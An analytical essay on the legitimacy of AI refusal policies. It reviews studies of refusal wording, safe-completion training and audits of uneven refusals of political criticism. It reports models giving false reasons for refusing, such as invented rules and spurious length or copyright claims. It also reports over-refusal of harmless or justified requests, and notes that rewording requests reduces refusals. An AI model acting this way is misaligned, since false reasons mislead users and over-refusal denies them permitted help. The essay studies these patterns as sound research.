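- **Integration** means making important rules in places that a political community already accepts as entitled to make them. For private companies, this could be an industry code under a regulator's supervision or a professional body with public duties. The public could petition for changes, and the rule-makers would have to reply.
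- **Familiarity** means presenting rules and reasons in forms that people in that community know how to use, with plain language, stable terms, a log of changes and advance notice of important ones.
- **Contestation** means giving people a prompt and impartial second look at a decision, with remedies that can correct the rule as well as the case.

OpenAI's Spec already provides some familiarity but almost no integration. Collective Constitutional AI also did almost nothing for integration, as the public supplied the principles but Anthropic designed the exercise and decided what to do with the result. Under Abiri's alternative, "public constitutional AI", a public body would adopt the rules openly, give its reasons, and renew the rules by a public procedure.

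The difficulty is that Abiri defines legitimacy as a belief among the people subject to power. On that definition, it is an empirical question whether good procedure can replace authorisation, and some of the evidence in the article points the other way. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that the bare forms of law raised perceived legitimacy among people in China even for online censorship, without independent courts or guaranteed rights. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. In that case form and treatment improved people's opinion although the public had not written the rules. (Some respondents may have been wary of criticising censorship, which could affect the level of the ratings more than the differences between them.)

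Abiri answers that legitimacy based on form alone is fragile, especially in democracies, where people expect a say in the rules. This is plausible, and a single survey would not detect it. The history of social media gives it some support, but platforms also lost trust over privacy, advertising and other matters, so a lack of authorisation may not have caused their troubles. A direct test would show identical rules to users whose requests were refused and vary only the stated author: the company's staff, the staff after consulting 1,000 people, or a public body. Martel and colleagues came close when they compared expert panels with citizen juries, but their panels judged pieces of content and did not write the rules.

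The argument is much stronger as a claim about who ought to hold power. User approval, however broad, would not show that a company is entitled to set limits on speech for the public.

Public authorship also has problems. In the flyer example, the tenant wants to protest at a public housing office. If a government body writes the rule on protests at public buildings, it is writing rules for its own critics, and some tenants would trust a distant company more. It is also unclear which public should decide. Abiri accepts that one global set of rules would rarely win recognition everywhere and suggests a common base with local additions, but the same request could then get different answers on either side of a border. People may accept such differences in laws, but it is unknown whether they would accept them from a chatbot.

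### Choosing another provider

A provider could reply to Abiri and Van Loo that nobody has to use its model. The tenant can go to a competitor, and anyone who stays has agreed to the rules, just as customers agree to a shop's rules.

Philosophers have considered a similar argument about states, which holds that people consent to a government by staying in its country. David Hume objected that staying is not consent when leaving is so hard, and compared the subject to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Leaving an AI provider is far easier, so the argument is considerably stronger for providers than for governments. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to make clear what it can't help with, so that people can look elsewhere.

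However, staying counts as agreement only if users know the rules when they choose and competitors offer different ones. The first condition seems less likely to be met. Many of the rule-breakers in the Twitter survey didn't know that the site had rules on behaviour, and AI users also face filters that no document describes. The Reddit users who moved between chatbots did so mainly because the answers were unreliable, which suggests that people rarely choose a chatbot for its rules.

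Competitors seem to differ, and people with technical skills can also run and customise models on their own machines, including two that OpenAI has released for anyone to use. But providers face many of the same laws and share a fear of scandal, so a user may find that they all refuse certain requests.

The person refused often did not choose the model. Employees use the one their employer bought, and pupils use the one their school picked. The rules also affect people who don't use any model. Visitors who can't get into the housing office have as much at stake in the rule on blockades as the tenant does, and they can't protect themselves by switching providers.

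So the reply works reasonably well for an adult who picks a chatbot for private use and knows roughly what it refuses, but it is weak for everyone else. It also works against the purpose of the provider's rule, which is to stop blockades. If the tenant takes the provider's advice and gets the flyer from a competitor, the entrance will be blocked anyway.

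## Wording a refusal

A provider that has decided not to help with the blockade flyer still has to decide what the tenant will read. There are five common forms:

| Form | What the tenant might get |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't write this, because my provider doesn't allow help with blocking access to public buildings." |
| Redirection | "I can't write a flyer for a blockade, but I can write one for a rally on the pavement." |
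| Partial answer | A flyer against the rent rise that calls for a protest but says nothing about the entrance |
| Full answer with a caution | The blockade flyer, with a note that blocking the entrance may be illegal |

Models often combine these forms, and the reply in the original example gave both a reason and a redirection. A partial answer can also be open, with a note that the flyer leaves out the blockade, or silent, with only a milder flyer. If it is silent, the tenant may not notice that anything is missing.

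### What models write now

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, describe refusals with a scheme based on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people do with language. It looks at each reply in three layers:

- **Action:** whether the model delivered all, part or none of what the user asked for, whatever the reply claims.
- **Reason:** whether a reply that delivered nothing gave no reason, or cited the model's abilities, its provider's policy, or ethics.
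- **Wording:** whether the reply said no outright, and which of 11 other features it had, such as an apology, a hedge, sympathy, criticism of the request or an alternative.

Whether an AI gives a policy reason or an ethical one for refusing matters for procedural justice. If it says "My provider doesn't allow this," it makes the provider responsible for the refusal. If it says "Blocking the entrance could stop people getting help," it presents the request itself as the problem, and the tenant gets an argument about blockades without learning that a company has a rule about them.

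Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, which declined 77 per cent of the time. Of these refusals, 70 per cent gave an ethical reason, 23 per cent gave none, and only 6 per cent cited policy. The refusal in the flyer example is therefore unusual. Tyler's theory is about whether people accept an authority's right to make rules, but most refusals give users little sign that an authority has made a rule.

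The replies were also blunt, with nine in ten refusing outright and none hedging. Apologies appeared in more than 90 per cent of refusals by the OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in at most 4 per cent by early 2026. Still, 55 per cent of refusals offered help with something else, and 39 per cent supplied a real alternative. The last figure is approximate, because another model coded the replies and agreed with human coders on this feature only 83 per cent of the time.

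### What people like to read

Early research found that people dislike bare refusals most. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared bare refusals with factual, opinionated and diverting ones in two studies, one on technical limits and one on policy restrictions. Participants found the bare refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant, and generally appreciated the diverting ones.

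*Let Them Down Easy!* gives a fuller comparison. Its 480 American participants each put preset questions to four chatbots while playing a user with a benign or a malicious motive. They then rated the replies, which GPT-4o had written in advance, from 1 to 7. The regression results imply these averages:

| | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
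| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

People generally preferred replies that gave them more of what they had asked for, as outcome favourability would predict. The best test of process is to compare a bare refusal with one that gives a reason, since neither provides any help. Adding a reason improved perceived transparency much more than satisfaction. Satisfaction rose by 0.77 points, or 22 per cent of the gap between a bare refusal and a full answer, while transparency rose by 1.53 points, or 58 per cent of the equivalent gap.

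The researchers had told GPT-4o to make the partial answers deliberately vague and never to mention a limit, yet participants rated them as slightly more transparent than refusals that openly gave a reason. A provider that trained its models to maximise such ratings could end up withholding information without telling anyone. Users can't report an over-refusal they haven't noticed, and they may feel deceived if they discover it later. The study did not test partial answers that disclosed the limit, so it is unclear how much of their advantage would remain with disclosure.

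Participants also gave little credit for correct refusals. The form of the reply explained about 22 per cent of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, whereas the user's motive explained 0.04 per cent. This may be because the questions looked harmless and participants were only playing a part. One question was how vaccines work, and refusing to answer it looks odd even when the user is malicious and wants to write a speech against vaccines.

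*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send their own prompts to two models and vote for the better reply. Pasch trained a classifier to label the replies in 49,938 comparisons, separating ethical refusals from technical ones, in which the model lacked the knowledge or ability to answer.

| Type of reply | Won, all comparisons | Won, against an ordinary answer |
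|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical caution | 38% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because they can seem patronising. That is plausible, but the two kinds of refusal also respond to different prompts. If someone asks for today's gold price and neither model can look it up, a technical refusal may be compared with the other model's guess. A guess is easier to beat than a good answer to a question that one model refused on ethical grounds.

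The penalty for ethical refusals shrank under three conditions:

- **A clearly harmful prompt.** Refusals won 11 per cent of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt and 7 per cent when it did not. They did best on hate speech (17 per cent) and illegal activity (15 per cent). But 70 per cent of ethical refusals followed unflagged prompts, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games.
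- **A reply that addressed the prompt.** An increase of one standard deviation in the similarity between the refusal and the prompt went with a win rate 1.6 percentage points higher.
- **A longer reply.** An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a win rate 9 points higher.

The figure for length is weaker support for explaining refusals than it appears, because longer replies of every kind did better. Across the whole dataset, the same increase in length was associated with a win rate 7.9 points higher, so most of the benefit may come from a general preference for long replies. Pasch's measure also can't distinguish a long explanation from a long list of alternatives or a long lecture.

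The finding on harmful prompts is more useful because it suggests that people tolerate a refusal better when they can see the harm in the request itself, which they could not do in the vaccine example. The tenant's request mentions the blockade, so a refusal should make sense to the tenant, even if they resent it.

### When reasons stop helping

Even if giving a reason for a refusal helps once, it may not help every time. Nahar and colleagues showed participants 18 replies, of which none, two or four were refusals, depending on the group. Some participants read only that the system was unable to answer. Others also read that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

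Among participants who saw two refusals, adding reasons raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among those who saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects was significant. Participants who saw four refusals read each of the two reasons twice, so the reasons may have begun to look like stock phrases. Or people may stop caring why a system can't answer once it fails often enough.

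**These were all uncertainty refusals, and the result may not hold for policy refusals.** When a system refuses because it lacks information, the user has little to object to. A policy refusal withholds something the model could have provided and implies that something is wrong with the request. Giving a reason might matter more for policy refusals because there is a rule to justify, or less because the user rejects the rule.

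The refusal rates were also high, at 11 per cent of replies in one condition and 22 per cent in the other, whereas Pasch's classifier labelled only 2.7 per cent of Chatbot Arena replies as ethical refusals. An ordinary user may therefore rarely reach the point where explanations stop helping, but a crime novelist or a security researcher could reach it in an afternoon. Cutting over-refusals would probably help them more than improving the explanations.

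Reasons had no significant effect on participants' overall rating of the system at either frequency. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read reasons thought less badly of AI refusals in general. As in the police trials, people's opinion of the encounter was easier to improve than their opinion of the institution.

### From flat refusals to safe completions

OpenAI previously trained its models to either answer a request fully or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how much the outcome depended on phrasing. The o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and flatly refused the one that asked how to do it.

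The replacement, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, trains the model to consider whether its answer would be safe, instead of mainly judging the user's intent. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full. When details could be dangerous, it gives a safe completion, meaning general guidance without those details. When it can't safely help even in part, it declines politely, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

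If the tenant asked how sit-ins work, for example, a safe completion might cover their history and legal risks without planning one for the housing office. Users who state a harmful purpose should still get a refusal, even when they ask for general information the policy would otherwise allow.

In the later stage of training, one scoring model rates the helpfulness of each reply (h) and another rates its safety (s), both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is:

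r = h × s

Suppose the provider's rules class the blockade flyer as clearly unsafe. With invented scores, the three possible replies might compare as follows:

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blockade flyer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A reason and a rally flyer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, an unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe reply gets little unless it also helps. Giving reasons can raise the reward because the helpfulness score includes credit for "transparent, well-reasoned refusals". However, the scoring models are given only the request and the final reply, so they can reward a reason that sounds good but is false.

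This reverses an incentive that *Let Them Down Easy!* found in other training systems. People liked partial answers best of the refusal styles, but several of the scoring models it tested ranked them last, and the nine chatbots it studied rarely gave them.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged the new version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the old one in 30 per cent, with the rest ties. They rated 90 per cent of the new version's replies as safe, compared with 87 per cent of the old version's. The results are encouraging, but the reviewers hadn't wanted the answers themselves.

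In the automated tests, the same comparison showed the largest gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts, at more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain is due to how the scale is defined. A bare refusal gets the lowest score and a refusal with some safety advice gets the next one up, so a model can gain a point just by adding advice that the user may not want.

In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 per cent of its refusals. By GPT-5.3, released in 2026, OpenAI's refusals had moved from an apologetic style to one that redirected people more but also criticised their requests more. The researchers did not separate the effect of safe completions from that of other changes in training.

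Other researchers keep the explanations and alternatives but want the refusal itself to stay clear. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that preserves the boundary between answering and refusing, and shapes the rest of the reply to be constructive. This seems to fit procedural justice better than replacing refusals with safe content, because users still learn that the model declined something and can object.

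### Voice, neutrality, respect and trust

These studies cover the four elements of fair treatment unevenly.

| Element | Nearest test | What the studies did not vary |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Asking for the user's motive, then refusing anyway | Whether the user's explanation could change the decision |
| Neutrality | None | Evidence that other users get the same treatment |
| Respect | Five tones of refusal, with 22 writers | Courtesy alone, in a large randomised study |
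| Trust | Giving a reason | What users learn about the provider's motives |

In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing voice and respect. They interviewed 22 creative writers about a chatbot's refusals of harmless requests, such as outlining a story. The chatbot told the writers why they shouldn't rely on AI for the task and suggested other activities, using a standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational or critical tone. In one version, it asked about the writer's motive before refusing.

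Some writers valued the question because it made them think about why they were using AI. Others disliked it, including one who said they might not have a motive they could put into words. Their answers could not change the outcome, so the writers were much like the students in the 1990 workload experiment who gave their views after the decision.

The writers also disagreed about what wording was respectful. Those who thought of AI as a tool wanted direct, neutral language and felt that opinionated explanations were "scolding". Those who wanted a collaborator found the same explanations caring, and a few enjoyed being provoked. Most wanted both an explanation and an alternative, so the content of a refusal may be easier to standardise than its tone. However, the study included only 22 people and its refusals had no rule behind them, so it is more useful for deciding what to test than for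 deciding how to word a policy refusal.

For trust, the studies varied whether people got a reason, but not what the reason revealed about the provider. A tenant might react differently to "this protects visitors who need the office" and "this protects us from being sued". The studies did not test neutrality at all, because participants saw only their own conversations. If the rule also applies to flyers for the landlord's side, a provider could easily add that to the refusal, and researchers could easily test the effect.

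Most of these studies also used ratings or votes, which measure liking rather than acceptance of the provider's right to make the rule. None recorded whether users followed the rule after being refused. Pasch excluded conversations longer than one exchange, partly because they could include attempts to get round a refusal, but a study of voluntary compliance would need data on those attempts. Qin and colleagues came closest, by defining acceptance as willingness to reflect on the refusal instead of ignoring it or switching to another AI system. However, they relied on what writers said in interviews and did not track what the writers did afterwards.

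### What reasons cost

The smallest drawback of explaining a refusal is the added length. Some of the writers complained about responses with "a lot of useless things", and a paragraph of explanation will annoy someone who has already read it several times. But the reasons that worked in Nahar and colleagues' experiment added fewer than ten words to the refusal. A provider could give the reason in one sentence and link to the full rule.

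Lecturing is a more serious problem, because it can undo the respect that giving a reason is supposed to show. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that chatbots tend to moralise even when they open with an apology. An apology therefore doesn't guarantee a respectful refusal, and the recent decline in apologies may matter less than how the rest of the refusal is worded.

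Li and colleagues found criticism of the request in about 40 per cent of refusals on suicide and self-harm, where users may already feel ashamed and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Sympathetic wording can also cause problems, as in some refusals of violent requests that urged the user to see a mental health professional, which implies that the user is ill. Neither study tested how users react, but a tenant who is told that blockades are irresponsible, or who is told they seem to be struggling with anger, could reasonably feel insulted. Stating the rule and its purpose avoids both the criticism and the suggestion of illness.

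The hardest drawback to avoid is that a reason can help people get round the rule. A tenant who is told that the model can't help with blocking access can ask instead for a flyer inviting 200 neighbours to stand in the doorway at nine o'clock. An honest user needs the same information to change the plan to a rally on the pavement, and the provider can't give it to honest users without also giving it to people who want to evade the rule.

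How much this matters depends partly on what the model checks. Under the old training, o3's refusal depended on how the user phrased the fireworks request, so a precise reason would have shown a misuser which words to change. If the model checks what its answer would enable, rewording helps a misuser less, because the doorway flyer would still result in a blocked entrance. Safe completions should therefore make it safer to give reasons, although no study here tested this.

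How much the provider should explain also depends on the possible harm. A successful workaround for the flyer might close an office for a morning, so the provider can explain exactly where the limit lies. For a request about making a pathogen more infectious, the provider should name the general rule but not say which detail triggered the refusal.

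## Applying the rules evenly

Even a well-explained refusal loses its force if the tenant learns that a landlords' group asked for a flyer to blockade the same office and got one. An AI model can fall short of neutrality in four ways:

- The same request gets different answers. The tenant resends the message word for word and receives the flyer.
- Similar requests get different answers. The model turns the tenants down but helps the landlords.
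- The answer depends on the language or the user. A neighbour asks in Polish, or from a paid account, and gets the flyer.
- The stated rule differs from the practice. The model tells the tenant that it never writes protest flyers, then writes one for the next user.

The tenant can check for one kind of unevenness in seconds by resending a message. Detecting most other kinds takes an audit, in which researchers send a model many requests that differ in one respect and count the refusals.

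### The same request, asked again

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that audits models every two weeks. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and asked the models to repeat each page. Wikipedia's text is neutral and free to copy, so there is little reason to refuse. In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the pages, GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent, and the chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese.

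GPT-4.1 refused about 120 pages in a typical round but changed its answer on 173 pages from one round to another, so much of what it refused depended on when someone asked. DeepSeek's model, working in English, refused about 78 pages in a typical round and changed its answer on only seven. It was far more consistent than GPT-4.1, although many of its refusals concerned topics that China censors.

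An answer can change by chance or because the provider has changed the model. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse more pages about abortion, so Dai and colleagues sent it several pages another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page before. If there had been four earlier rounds, a page with a 75 per cent chance of refusal would have escaped refusal in all four only about once in 256 tries (0.25⁴). The model had probably changed, although OpenAI had not announced a change of policy on abortion.

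In late August, the same model's refusals of pages about Israel's global image had risen from 20 to 60 per cent within two weeks. Dai and colleagues note that ceasefire talks over Gaza were in the news at the time, and that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills in early September. They accept that any link to political pressure is speculation. Each topic also had at most ten pages, so the rise for Israel amounts to no more than four pages.

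### The same request in another language

On topics that Chinese censors restrict, DeepSeek's model refused 31.4 per cent of pages in English and 30.5 per cent in Chinese, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-5. The subjects it refused most often differed by language. In English, they were freedom of speech and liberalism, and in Chinese, they were the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. The model also gave reasons for its refusals more often in English. In an early trial with a text about Taiwan, it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but complied in Russian.

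Counting refusals can also miss unequal treatment. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek's model to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it once replied with different text that called the island an "inalienable part of China". Their refusal rates leave out such replies.

American models can also give different answers in different languages. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a *Nature* study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it said that depends on the definition. The researchers found that models pick up such differences from training text that governments have influenced, but they found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

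There is much less evidence about differences between users. The refusal audits described here all sent their requests through developers' interfaces, and none compared identical requests from different people.

### Criticising governments

The largest audit of how models treat similar requests is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on seven kinds of request. Two asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support a government. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

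Each request targeted a public office, an office-holder, an institution or the government as a whole in one of ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either lack such laws or hardly enforce them. The researchers sent every request five times from an Australian internet address and received 13,524 responses. They identified refusals with automated classifiers, which agreed with human reviewers on 97 per cent of a test sample.

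On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests for critical material about the permissive jurisdictions and 34 per cent about the restrictive ones. The averages hide large differences between models. These are the rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
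| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google makes both Gemini models, so a company-wide policy on criticising leaders is unlikely to explain the gap in Gemini 3 Pro. The models refused 41 per cent of requests for opinions about each group and nearly all requests involving violence (94 per cent for the permissive group and 92 per cent for the restrictive one), so they were not simply reluctant to discuss the restrictive countries.

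When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, often because of the danger. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest there, 57 per cent mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent of the 145 such answers about permissive ones.

The requests may not have been alike. A flyer attacking the king could put its author in prison in Thailand but not in Britain. The Oversight Board's flyer prompt began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned and gave no indication that the user was in Australia, so a model could reasonably treat the user as someone in Bangkok. The prompt therefore doesn't match the Board's example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China. The limerick prompt is a better test because it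 mentions no protest, and models generally refused limericks less often than flyers.

Concern for the user's safety can't explain all the refusals, though. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, although people there can freely criticise the government. Some models may have learned to treat certain subjects as sensitive regardless of local law. Even if the user is in Bangkok, a model could write the flyer and warn about the law, which would leave the decision to the person taking the risk.

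The audit has other limits. It used only English and a single wording for each kind of request. It tested the underlying models with the cloud companies' extra filters switched off, so users of finished apps may get different results. The researchers chose the ten jurisdictions by hand. Meta funds the Board through a trust and makes one of the tested models, but it had no role in the research, and its model did not perform well.

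The audit cannot identify the cause of the gap either. Suzor, one of the Board members behind the study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects, without any deliberate censorship. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that several AI companies did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

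The Board warns that its results may not apply to later versions of the models. The prompts are public, so providers and outsiders can repeat the test on current models.

### Rules that appear only in the refusal

The audit also found models citing rules that they didn't follow. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 five times for a protest flyer against each of several leaders. It refused every time for Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the crown prince of Saudi Arabia, and four times out of five for each of the presidents of Turkey and Taiwan. One refusal about Turkey's president stated that the rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". Yet the model wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles.

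Gemini 3 Pro refused to write three of the five flyers against Xi, and said in one reply that it doesn't produce political advocacy or attack world leaders. It wrote every flyer against the leaders of the United States, Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and Turkey. As far as the Oversight Board could tell, the rules the models cited did not exist. Eight of the ten models claimed at some point that they could not create material against particular leaders, but created it at other times.

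Models also give false reasons that have nothing to do with policy. In the audit by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70 per cent of its refusals. When it declined to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs, it gave the page's "extraordinary length" as one reason, but it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. It also sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

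The reason stated in a refusal is generated text, like the rest of the reply. If training has made a model avoid a subject, a neutral-sounding reason such as "I don't criticise any political leader" is a plausible way to complete the refusal.

Citing an invented rule probably harms perceived legitimacy more than giving no reason. A user can expose the invention by asking for the same flyer about a different leader. It also misleads honest users about what to change. A user who believes the text is too long will shorten it, and one who believes the provider bans all political flyers will give up or go elsewhere. None of these audits measured how users react to discovering a false reason, so the damage to trust is an inference.

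The Oversight Board recommends that providers clearly notify users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer. For legal restrictions, the notice should identify the restriction and its jurisdiction. Meta adopted similar notices for removed posts in 2024. The Board also wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests, publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law, and check whether their models have learned restrictive norms by accident. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026) notes that these recommendations do not bind the companies, because the Board can issue binding ones only to Meta.

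Such notices would work best where a filter or a written policy stops the answer, since the provider can record which one it was. They would be much harder to provide if a model picked up the habit of refusing from its training text, because nobody made a decision to report. In that case, the provider could at least check the model's stated reason against its published rules and remove from that reason any rule it hasn't published.

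### Asking a model for its rules

The tenant might try to avoid all this by asking the model in advance what it will refuse. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested how reliable the answer would be. Four models answered five questions about their policy in each of 45 categories of request, such as copyright infringement or financial advice. They described when they would refuse, when they would help, and whether the wording mattered. A judge model then sorted each policy into one of four types:

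- absolute: the model always refuses
- conditional: it refuses unless the request meets stated conditions
- adaptive: both the conditions and the framing of the request matter
- opaque: the answer is too vague to test

Mittal then sent the models real requests in new conversations, which produced 47,496 observations. A category's consistency score is the share of testable requests on which the model's behavior matched its stated policy.

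| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Consistency score | Refused harmful requests | Refused reworded versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 44% | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |

The two models whose stated rules were most often absolute were also the least consistent, though four models are too few to establish a trend. For every model, most violations were cases where it helped despite its stated rule of always refusing. The reworded versions, which included misspellings, dialect and translations, greatly reduced refusals. A user who writes unusual English could therefore get a different decision from one who writes standard English.

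The score for o4-mini somewhat overstates its performance because it excludes the 13 of 45 categories in which the model gave no testable policy. In some of these, the model replied only that it couldn't share that information. All four models stated the same type of rule in only five categories (11 per cent).

A low score doesn't always mean bad behaviour. DeepSeek's model claimed that it would always refuse to help with religious proselytising, then wrote a cheerful Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The post seems harmless, so the mistake was in the stated rule. Mittal acknowledges that the structured questions may have pushed models towards absolute answers. The design is also flawed because the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was one of the four models being judged, although the paper describes it as external to them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 87 per cent of its classifications, so the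 overlap probably didn't change the main result.

The audit compares a model with its own description of its rules, not with the rules its provider publishes. A model can contradict its own description while following the provider's rules, or consistently follow a rule that the provider never wrote. For the tenant, asking the model is therefore a poor substitute for looking up the provider's rules.

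### How sure to be of a gap

A provider can check its own model's neutrality with matched pairs, meaning two requests that are identical except for one feature that shouldn't matter under the rule. For the flyer, that feature is who is protesting. (The same method can test for left-right slant by swapping the parties.)

Suppose a tester sends 200 requests for landlords and the same 200 for tenants, and the model refuses 14 per cent of the landlords' requests and 34 per cent of the tenants'. The standard error of the 20-point gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one test to another, is:

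SE = √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 200 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.042

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of about plus or minus 8 points, so the true gap probably lies between 12 and 28 points.

This formula treats the two sets as unrelated, even though their requests are paired. Suppose the model refused both versions in 20 pairs, which means it refused only the tenants' version in 48 and only the landlords' in 8. Accounting for the pairing reduces the margin of error to about 7 points, because it removes some of the variation that comes from the wording of the requests.

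Repeating requests can make a sample look larger than it is. In the Oversight Board's audit, each model received at most 200 requests for critical material per group, made up of 40 different requests sent five times each. If a model always answers a given request the same way, the repeats add no information and the real sample is 40. Claude Sonnet 4 came close to this, giving the same answer at least four times out of five for eight of the nine leaders whose flyer results the Board describes.

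The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. With five repeats and a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 4.2 times as large, so the margin of error is about twice as wide, at 17 points instead of 8. Repeats still show whether a model answers the same request consistently, but a tester who wants a precise estimate of the gap needs more requests.

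Pooling several models causes a similar problem. Ten models provide up to 2,000 requests per group, but the apparent margin of less than 3 points is misleading for a claim about AI models in general, because the audit covered only ten and they behaved very differently. The eight models in the table above have gaps of 0, 0, 1, 26, 28, 29, 30 and 43 points. If each model counts as one observation, the average gap is 20 points, with a margin of 14.

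Each group also had only five jurisdictions, and one can differ greatly from the rest, as Taiwan did. The Board's statistical model, which allowed for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets, estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.75 to 27.1. Treating every response as independent would give an odds ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 2.7 to 3.7. The two estimates differ partly because the Board's compares refusals within the same AI model, while the simpler one averages over models that refuse often and models that never refuse. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is much less certain than one might expect from 13,524 responses.

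### When the rule itself is the problem

GPT-5.2 refused almost equal shares of requests about permissive and restrictive jurisdictions, so it did well on neutrality. A model that refused to write any flyer against any leader would do just as well, because comparing refusal rates doesn't show whether the model should have refused.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied requests for help getting round someone else's rule, such as a landlord's, an employer's or a government's. They generated 1,290 cases involving 19 kinds of authority. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the others, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. Automated checks kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the problem immediately.

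Across 18 model versions from seven families, the models declined 75.4 per cent of requests to get round these defective rules, compared with about 96 per cent for sound ones. So the quality of the rule made some difference, but not much. Leaving out requests that called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system, the models still declined 59.6 per cent of the rest.

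Lack of understanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the refusals. The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5 per cent of the cases with defective rules, and often refused anyway. That figure is probably too high, because the judge model was quicker than human reviewers to conclude that a reply contained such reasoning.

More permissive models weren't better at telling defective rules from sound ones. Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent of requests to get round defective rules, but also 33.5 per cent of requests to get round sound ones. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with no more than 11 per cent of requests about defective rules.

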